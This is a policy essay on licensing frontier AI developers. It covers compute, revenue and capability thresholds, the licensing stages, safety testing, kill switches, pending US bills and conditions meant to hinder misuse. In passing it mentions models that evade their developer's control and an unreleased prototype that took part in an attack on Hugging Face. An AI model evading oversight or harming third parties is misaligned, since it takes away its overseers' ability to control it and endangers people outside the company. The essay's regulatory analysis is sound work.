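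In principle, a regulator can check a developer's reported compute from outside, because cloud companies already bill customers by the hour for each chip. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it reported a tenth of that, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference. Checking is harder when the developer owns its data centres, because it then keeps the records itself. Some researchers have proposed building verification into the chips. There is also no industry standard for measuring and reporting compute.

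Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so working out which of them would be above the lines is partly guesswork. When the journal article appeared, estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above the European line and no known model above 10²⁶, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers have since trained much larger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted in 2025 that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably pass any compute line legislators drew at the time.

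### What the count misses

A compute threshold works better the more closely compute tracks what a model can do. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A rule that relies on two proxies can easily drift from its purpose. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

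The drift began in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, when OpenAI released a model called o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and they note that programming skill matters for cyber attacks.

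Models of this kind also perform better when they reason for longer. A hacker who pays for an hour of reasoning may get a better result than one who pays for a minute. A threshold based on training can't account for this difference, because both hackers use the same model.

Reinforcement learning has also made the compute count less certain. When legislators first adopted compute lines, the usual view was that about 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected that share to grow. Yet many published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's count is more complete because it includes the later stages, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that an operation spent on later training can add far more ability than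 one spent on pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many improvements from later training are worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. After a fivefold improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one at the American line.

Legislators would also have to define what counts as training. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The EU counts the compute used to generate that text, but other legislators might not. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other difficult cases. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, so that some of the work is done twice. A model may keep learning after release, which leaves no clear end to training. And a large model may discover a better design for a small one, which then needs so little compute that it falls below the threshold.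 Legislators could settle all these points, but two states might settle them differently, and a developer would have an incentive to prefer the method of counting that kept it below the threshold.

The same problem is worse with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for far less compute. Even if the count includes the compute used to produce the answers, it would probably leave out the compute used to train the large model.

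A developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each working on one piece of a task such as searching a company's network for weaknesses. Each model may have been trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably doubt that such a system is safer than a single large model just because its parts needed less training.

A fixed compute threshold weakens over time as training methods improve. Research from 2024 or earlier, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in three years. If the requirement fell threefold a year, which is slightly faster, it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴. At either rate, a model as able as one at today's American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below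 the European threshold of 10²⁵ within three years.

Those rates are for training. Running a finished model has also become cheaper, but that doesn't change how many operations it took to train. Cheaper chips, however, let more developers afford 10²⁶ FLOP, so a fixed threshold catches more of them. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, while more than 200 had by the time of the journal article. A compute threshold can therefore catch ordinary models from companies that buy a lot of cheap computing and miss dangerous ones from companies that train efficiently.

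Specialised scientific models are an even harder case. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, to look for the most poisonous molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Someone would still have had to make them, but a general-purpose compute threshold would not catch a tool this small. Executive Order 14110 dealt with part of the problem by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of a virus. A regulator would still have to establish how much of a model's data was biological, and a developer could mix in enough ordinary text to argue that most of it wasn't.

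### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute accept most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommends it as an initial filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. A filter only has to pick out the models that deserve closer review, and that review may show that most of them are harmless.

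The cost of training also helps keep small firms outside the licensing requirement. Altman said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, which is more than any university department could afford. And a developer at the frontier can't easily avoid a compute threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods it would end up with a worse model. These are advantages over a test of a model's abilities, which a developer can run only after it has paid for the training and created the danger.

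Regulators can also change the threshold. The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold as algorithms and chips improve, and Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to keep the American one up to date. American agencies are often slow to change rules because they normally have to invite public comments first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that Congress could let an agency change the number immediately and take comments afterwards. A more elegant idea is to set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then refer to 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. But there is no agreed set of tasks for measuring algorithms, comparable to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation.

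After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. They also saw merit in a compute threshold, but in 2025 they advised legislators to combine it with other measures. That seems right, especially for a licence. A badly chosen threshold does little harm if developers above it only have to fill in a form. If they need consent to release a model, it does real damage by restricting the wrong developers, and it gives the public false comfort if developers who should need a licence are left out.

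### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easier for legislators to understand than FLOP. New York's RAISE Act applies its most extensive duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Auditors and tax authorities already check revenue every year, so a regulator would have little to measure itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all far above the threshold.

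A revenue threshold alone would not work, since it would cover every large supermarket chain. The state laws avoid this by also requiring that the developer has trained a model above the compute line. Adding a revenue condition to the compute line exempts small companies that spend heavily on one ambitious model, but it also exempts some large ones. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell has no revenue. A developer also earns nothing directly from a model that it gives away for download, although a criminal can use that model as easily as one that costs $20 a month.

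A revenue threshold also takes effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a young company could have a very successful launch in January and not count as a large developer until the following January. That delay may not matter much for a rule about publishing reports. But if the rule required a licence to release a model, the company would not need one during the year when officials knew least about it.

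A threshold based on research spending avoids some of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any individual or company that spent more than $1 billion on the relevant research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The relevant research is work on advanced models that learn from large and varied data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above. This rule would cover a company that had investors but no customers, and one that kept its best model for its own use. Both would know before training began whether they needed a licence. The rule would not cover a bank that spent $1 billion on software to detect fraud.

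Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a line to need changing less often than a compute line and present the figure as an illustration. Legislators could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or require both heavy spending and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

However, checking would be harder than they imply. Published accounts may give a company's total research budget, but they rarely separate general-purpose AI from everything else. Google would have to decide whether an engineer who improves both a chatbot and a search engine is doing AI research, and for how many days a week. A regulator would need access to internal budgets to challenge the answer. With a threshold of $1 billion, this would matter mainly for companies that spend close to that amount, because the largest would be well above it however they divided their engineers' time.

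Spending, like revenue, measures a developer's size rather than the danger of its models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead in America, and also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as frontier developers. A spending threshold would probably cover all six, but it might miss a low-spending company that distilled its model from one of theirs. The article also names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China as frontier developers, but an American regulator might never see the budgets needed to tell whether they exceed the threshold.

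### Testing what a model can do

If the worry is that someone will use a model to break into computers, the obvious test for requiring a licence is whether the model is good at it. Koessler and her colleagues consider a model's capabilities a better guide to risk than the compute used to train it, and suggest using capabilities to decide when a developer must add safeguards.

The United States adopted a trigger of this kind in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can then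 choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it shows how a licence based on capability might work.

The 2026 order's trigger is narrow because it tests only for hacking ability. The broad definition in the earlier Executive Order 14110 described help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber attacks, and escape from human control. A model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered by the 2026 order.

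Outsiders can't tell which models are covered either. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, noted that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much of the process officials will make public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the framework that the White House agreed with leading companies that August. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, which users can't download, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

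The most likely candidates are Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose release the government restricted in June, before the framework existed. The NSA may be considering many more. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

The benchmark is secret so that developers can't train a model to do badly on its questions while leaving it just as useful to a hacker. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT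 Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. Assessors with security clearance could check the work without revealing the test.

A secret threshold would be harder to defend for a compulsory licence. The 2026 order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, which is adequate for a voluntary scheme. But if releasing a model without a licence were an offence, developers would need to know in advance which models required one. The law could list the kinds of ability that require a licence, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, while only the test questions stayed secret.

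Even with a good test, it is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A slight change in the wording of a question can change the score, and a model that fails today may succeed next month when someone connects it to better tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that two competent teams may also reach different conclusions about the same model. The developer's legal position would then depend on which team it hired. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities also applies here, unless the law requires someone else to look for them.

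A more basic choice is whether the licensing threshold should rise as the best models improve. If it does, last year's most dangerous model stops being covered as soon as better ones appear, even though it is still as useful to criminals as before. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper and more efficient models. A fixed standard of ability would cover these models, which a rising one would miss, but the number of developers needing a licence would grow every year.

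In principle, a regulator could set a limit on risk itself instead of using these stand-ins. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. Koessler and colleagues regard risk as the ideal basis for such decisions but consider estimates for AI far too unreliable to determine which developers are covered. Aircraft engineers have decades of records of part failures, but nobody has comparable records of terrorists seeking help from chatbots. A developer that needed a low estimate could also probably find an expert to provide one.

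### "And" or "or"

Most laws use more than one trigger because every trigger misses something. Whether a developer must meet all of the triggers or only one matters as much as where the thresholds are set. Requiring all of them covers fewer developers, which lowers the risk of burdening developers with rules that are too broad but raises the risk of leaving the public unprotected.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance criterion and added a cost threshold. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. It also covered models made by further training a covered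 model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

The May version would have covered a developer that used better algorithms in 2027 to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024 with only 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also have covered a developer that spent $60 million on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using cheap chips. The final version would have exempted both. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. Bullock and colleagues explain that the earlier version guarded against missing capable models as training became more efficient, and the later one against covering cheap models as computing became less expensive.

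A licence meant to prevent misuse has more reason to cover developers that meet any one of several tests, rather than only those that meet them all. A model can be useful to an attacker however it was developed and whether or not its developer made a profit. The EU comes closest to this approach, because the Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. An American licensing law could similarly cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, and any other developer whose model reaches a published standard of dangerous ability. The spending test would let the largest developers know before they start training that they need a licence.

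That arrangement leaves everyone else uncertain about whether they will need a licence. A company with 30 employees might train a model to help programmers, discover in testing that it is also very good at hacking into banks, and then need a licence it had never planned to apply for.

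## How a licence would be granted, kept and withdrawn

A developer above the threshold would need permission to proceed, but the main designs differ on how early. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider licensing the release "and potentially the development" of frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving new types of aircraft, and would involve the licensing agency before, during and after training. Smith would attach conditions to data centres as well as to training and release.

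*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes separate licences for computing, training and applications. In April 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed requiring a licence only for release. Their proposal is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the entry *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

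| Design | Data centre | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| *Certified Safe* | Security checked with the training application | Authorisation | Certificate with conditions |
| ControlAI | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for each application |
| The four senators | Sellers report large purchases and vet customers | Notice to the agency | Licence, in tiers |

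Suppose Larkfield, an invented company with a popular chatbot, plans to train its next model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would take about 87 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The planned computation is 30 times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and three times the senators' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so either scheme would cover it.

### Approving the data centre

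Larkfield rents its chips from a cloud company. Using Microsoft and OpenAI as his example, Smith describes a version with three licences in which the cloud company would apply first. Its application would describe the site, the hardware and the measures that protect a model's parameters from thieves and disloyal staff. ControlAI would also require the cloud company to track its chips and verify its customers' identities.

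Inspectors could then count the chips and find out who can copy files off the network. The agency could approve the site, refuse it, or approve it only for smaller models until the owner had fixed a weakness. Smith would start this early because a competing country could steal a model from a badly protected site during training. A licence to release the model would come too late to prevent that.

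Even a good inspection could miss some routes into a system, such as the vendor system through which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos. It could also be unclear which of two licence holders was responsible for a breach. If a thief used a Larkfield engineer's password on the cloud company's servers, the two companies could blame each other unless their licences specified what each had to guard.

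ControlAI sets a very low threshold for data centres. About 250 of Larkfield's 100,000 chips could perform 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, but they would need more than three years to train a model at ControlAI's training threshold. The low threshold would make it harder for a developer to split a training run among many small sites. But universities and ordinary companies would need a licence for machines that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

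### Permission to train

Larkfield itself would apply next. Under *Certified Safe*, it would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training, and show that the agreed security measures were in place. ControlAI asks for a plan to manage the risks, including procedures for shutting down the system. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a risk assessment before training and a standard against large jumps in ability between generations of models, though they say such practices are at an early stage.

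The forecast is the weakest part of the application. The agency would be judging a model that didn't exist yet, using estimates from the only company with the data to make them. Larkfield would have a reason to predict modest abilities, because the agency might refuse it a licence if the forecast was frightening. A forecast is therefore poor evidence of safety, but it gives the agency something to check the model against later. The agency could more reliably judge things that already existed, such as the company's security and past conduct.

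Waiting for the agency's decision could be expensive. If Larkfield paid $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle chips would cost it $4.8 million a day, and a three-month wait would roughly double the computing cost of the run. Larkfield would probably find other work for the chips, but a smaller company with only one project might run out of money.

The senators avoid this problem by requiring only notice. Larkfield would have to tell the agency about the run but could start without waiting for approval. It would still have to guard the model against theft and build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

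Smith mentions another possibility, which is to require a licence only for release but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Larkfield would then have a strong incentive to take security seriously, since a lapse could leave it unable to sell a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the agency would learn about the lapse only after the model existed, and perhaps after someone had stolen it.

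### Tests during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test them while the run continues. Smith would require evaluations at regular intervals. In *Certified Safe*, the agency and the developer also use the training period to agree on requirements for the finished model. The agency lists specific requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.

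The agency might require, for example, that the model give no significant help to untrained people who want to grow a dangerous virus. Larkfield could propose to recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and compare how far each group gets in growing a harmless virus. The agency could accept the plan or ask for more volunteers and more time in the laboratory.

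Checkpoints also show whether the forecast was accurate. Suppose Larkfield predicted that the model wouldn't be able to break into a well-defended network until the end of the run, but it can do so after 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the way through. The agency could let the run continue, demand tighter security first, or order a pause until Larkfield explained the error. *Certified Safe* recommends using checkpoint estimates to judge how predictable and manageable training is. A badly wrong forecast would be a warning even if the ability itself was tolerable, because it would suggest that Larkfield didn't understand its model.

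Reassuring test results from a checkpoint are less informative, because later stages of training can add a lot of ability. The agency would have to repeat the tests on the finished model, with whatever tools Larkfield planned to connect to it.

### Permission to release

After training, Larkfield would carry out the planned experiments and the agency would verify the results. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, if the model met every requirement, the agency would issue a "model deployment card" with the legal conditions of release and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

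The agency could also grant a licence that restricts how a model is released. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under safeguards in between. Under the senators' tiers, the agency could license a low-risk model for anyone to download, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. If Larkfield's model was poor at biology but excellent at finding software flaws, the agency might license the full version for security firms and a more restricted version for the public.

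The senators would let the agency consider only whether a model has sufficient safeguards against the four dangers they name. That would protect Larkfield from being refused over its model's political opinions, for example. But it would also stop the agency from refusing a model simply because it tended to evade its developer's control.

ControlAI's application licence would apply to companies that build products on Larkfield's model. A start-up that wanted to use it to sort hospital referrals would have to declare that purpose and sector. The agency would automatically approve any application that closely resembled an existing one and added no significant abilities. Without this shortcut, applications could easily overwhelm the agency. But a few lines of code that connect a model to a network scanner might look insignificant and still make the model much more useful to a hacker.

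The law would also need to say what happens if the agency takes too long. *Certified Safe* describes how the United States dealt with this when regulating drugs. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the limit to 180 days.

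Larkfield would prefer a 60-day deadline, since rivals might overtake its model within months. But if missing the deadline means automatic approval, a short deadline gives developers a reason to submit complicated applications that a busy agency can't review in time. If it means refusal, an agency with too few experts could block a harmless model indefinitely. As a compromise, the law could let the agency extend the deadline once, provided it gives written reasons that Larkfield could challenge in court.

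While the agency reads the test results, Larkfield's engineers might already be using the unlicensed model to write software, and no customer would notice. *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, as one of five major challenges for its scheme. To prevent internal use before a licence is granted, the law would have to treat it as a kind of release.

### Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough

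All these designs rely on tests to tell safe models from dangerous ones. *Certified Safe* copies aviation because certification has worked well there. In 2024 it cited only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, in an industry with more than ten million flights a year. But a model is harder to test than a wing. Engineers know a great deal about how wings fail, and tests of a model also have to account for criminals who search for weak points in its safeguards. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design a reliable experiment for each.

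A clean test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose that testers make n separate attempts to get Larkfield's model to help with an attack, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes at all would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If all n attempts in a test fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is about one in 1,000. If people with bad intentions made 100,000 attempts a year, as many as 100 might work.

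That might be acceptable for fraudulent emails, but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that criminals would try the same sorts of thing as the testers. Criminals would look for methods that the testers had missed, and anyone who found one could share it.

The agency could grant a licence with more confidence if the model lacked the dangerous ability altogether. The experiment with volunteers should therefore use a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. If that version helps the volunteers no more than a search engine does, it matters much less whether someone later gets around the model's refusals. If it helps them more, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, and the agency has to decide how many failures it can accept.

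Some supporters of mandatory testing admit that the science isn't ready. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece that favours licensing private organisations to verify models, concedes that testers can't say when they have "tested enough to call a system safe". It adds that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about safety still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they have chosen. Better access and independent testers would make the results more trustworthy, but 3,000 failed attempts still wouldn't prove that a system is safe.

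The agency has good reason to refuse a licence if the model guides even one group of novices most of the way to a weapon. Otherwise, it might reasonably license a limited release and monitor it closely.

### Monitoring and renewal

New dangers can emerge after release, so Smith suggests that a licence could require Larkfield to monitor users' requests and the model's answers, and to report and deal with any danger it found. Anderljung and colleagues also propose that developers repeat the risk assessment after any significant discovery about what a model can do. For example, if a hobbyist published a program that let Larkfield's model work unsupervised for a week, the original hacking tests would no longer reflect the product people were using.

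Larkfield would also keep changing the model, and requiring approval for every change would delay repairs to the safeguards. The law could borrow ControlAI's rule for similar applications. Larkfield could make small changes without approval, but would need it for any change that raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous ability by more than an agreed amount. It would have to rerun those tests after each change, though it could automate many of them.

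A licence could also expire after, say, a year. Larkfield would then have to show that the model still met the standard, and the agency could use tests developed since it first approved the model. The agency would instead have to make a case against Larkfield if it wanted to withdraw the licence early.

Renewal could become a formality, especially if the agency had a queue of new models to examine. Developers would also replace many models before renewal was due. If the licence belonged to the company, the agency could instead review how Larkfield had run its business over the year, including how quickly it had reported misuse and whether its forecasts had been accurate.

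### The bills before Congress

Several bills would put parts of this process into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Superintelligence Act.

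| Bill | Trigger | Licensed act | Regulator | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Release | Commerce Department | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | None, but the government tests models before internal or external use | Commerce Department | The secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | 10²⁶ FLOP in the July version | None | Commerce Department | The government can block dangerous models |
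| Ban Superintelligence Act | AI that the secretary defines as advanced | Development and deployment | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permits required; development paused until rules exist |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licence. Hashim and colleagues consider this, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under the SAFE AI Act, as they describe it, the model would have to meet federal safety standards, but the commerce secretary would have to step in to block it. The difference would matter most if officials could not decide. Larkfield's model would then stay off the market under the MONITOR Act, but under the SAFE AI Act it could probably go on sale once it had passed the required tests.

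Hashim and colleagues nevertheless judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing, but the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would test models before the developer's staff used them, so the law could cover unreleased models such as the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how quickly a developer's models became more capable, which resembles the standard against large jumps in ability that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023.

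The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, when Larkfield might already have replaced its model. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have given the Energy Department only 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), but the department might have had to start with few experts and poor tests.

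The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July 2026. It set stricter duties for developers that spent more. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the original bill counted spending over the previous 36 months and included affiliated companies. Larkfield therefore could not have avoided the stricter duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

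The Ban Superintelligence Act would stop Larkfield's project before it began, because work on advanced AI would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would then need permits and would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary would decide what counted as advanced and could change the definition as the technology improved.

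Some models could never get a permit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. This definition could arguably cover the best models already in use, so the department might have no power to license Larkfield's model, however safe it was.

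The penalties also differ. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would help a victim in Hugging Face's position. Hawley and Blumenthal's daily fine would total at least $365 million a year. If Larkfield earned $10 billion a year from an unlicensed model, it could treat the minimum fine as a business expense.

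Sanders and Casar's bill would also punish individuals, with up to 20 years in prison, and Wilkins reports that it could ban employees from the industry for 10 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to customers, so these threats would probably deter more than a fine would. But an employee who had unintentionally helped to break the law might be too frightened to report it. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would be especially important under a law this severe.

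None of these bills is close to passing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

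### Suspension and withdrawal

Suppose Larkfield gets its licence and 40 million people use its model. A researcher then finds a series of questions that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. The agency could order Larkfield to block those questions, restrict some uses to vetted customers, go back to an older model or shut the service down. ControlAI's proposed security board could shut down a model or a single application, so it could stop a hacking tool built on Larkfield's model without cutting off a translation service that uses the same model.

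Larkfield would need the technical means to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This should be fairly easy for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

The harder problem is that customers may depend on the model. If hospitals used it to decide which patients to see first, a sudden shutdown could hurt people too. The agency might then hesitate to use its power, and Larkfield would know that. A licence could reduce the problem by requiring Larkfield to plan for a suspension before it releases the model. Larkfield might have to keep an older licensed model ready as a substitute and practise switching customers to it. The substitute would be less capable, but most customers would prefer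 it to having no model at all.

The agency could also punish the company without switching off the model. Suspending a model makes sense when that model has a dangerous flaw. But if Larkfield has hidden test results, the agency has a reason to distrust the whole company, and could forbid it to train or release anything new while existing services kept running under closer supervision. Larkfield would find this threat easier to believe than a shutdown, because the agency could carry it out without harming 40 million users.

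The law would have to specify how much evidence the agency needs. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". In October 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a more demanding test. Under that draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls.

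The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use against misuse. If Larkfield's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody knew of anyone trying, the company could argue that no attack was imminent. By the time the police discovered a plot, it might be too late. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft for arguably making it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model's release. A demanding test makes more sense for shutting down a service that millions of people use than for delaying one that nobody depends on yet.

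Withdrawing the licence does very little once a model's parameters are public, because the agency can't recall the copies. When the FDA recalled the poisonous medicine in 1937, nearly all its inspectors and chemists went out and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Each bottle they collected was one fewer that could kill someone, whereas removing one copy of a model achieves almost nothing if anyone else has another.

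A licence for open publication should therefore require stronger evidence than one the agency can take back. The agency could also use the senators' tiers as steps. Larkfield might begin with vetted customers, then offer the model to the public through its own service, and apply to publish the parameters only after collecting a year or two of records of how people tried to misuse it. Before approving publication, the agency should have experts remove the model's safeguards and train it further, because some people who download it will do the same.

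## How licence conditions would hinder misuse

A licence could restrain someone planning an attack with AI only through what it requires of the developer, because the attacker would not apply for one. Similarly, someone who wants to misuse a strong painkiller may not care about the law on medicines, but the pharmacist asks for a prescription because they could otherwise lose their licence.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do more to prevent misuse than a pharmacist can, because it can inspect each request and stop answering at any time. But it sees only the part of a crime that involves the model. If a fraudster drafts a letter with a chatbot and sends it by post, the developer may have a copy of the letter but won't learn who opened it.

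### The steps of misuse

To do harm with a model, a person has to get access to it, get useful help from it, carry out the act, and escape notice long enough to finish. A licence could require the developer to interfere at each step.

| Licence condition | Step it hinders | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access in tiers | Getting access | Outside users, including states that pose as customers |
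| Security against theft | Getting access | Thieves, foreign states and disloyal staff |
| Refusals and filters | Getting help | Outside users, and staff if the rules cover internal use |
| Monitoring of use | Carrying out the act | Outside users, and staff if somebody else checks the records |
| Account bans and incident reports | Escaping notice | Mainly outside users |

None of these conditions has to be perfect. Suppose that each of the four steps stops half of the attempts that reach it. Only one attempt in 16 would then succeed. But an attacker who can open a new account after each failure gets to try again, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

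1 − (15/16)ᵏ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 18 per cent for three attempts and 72 per cent for 20. Identity checks and bans therefore help partly by limiting the number of attempts.
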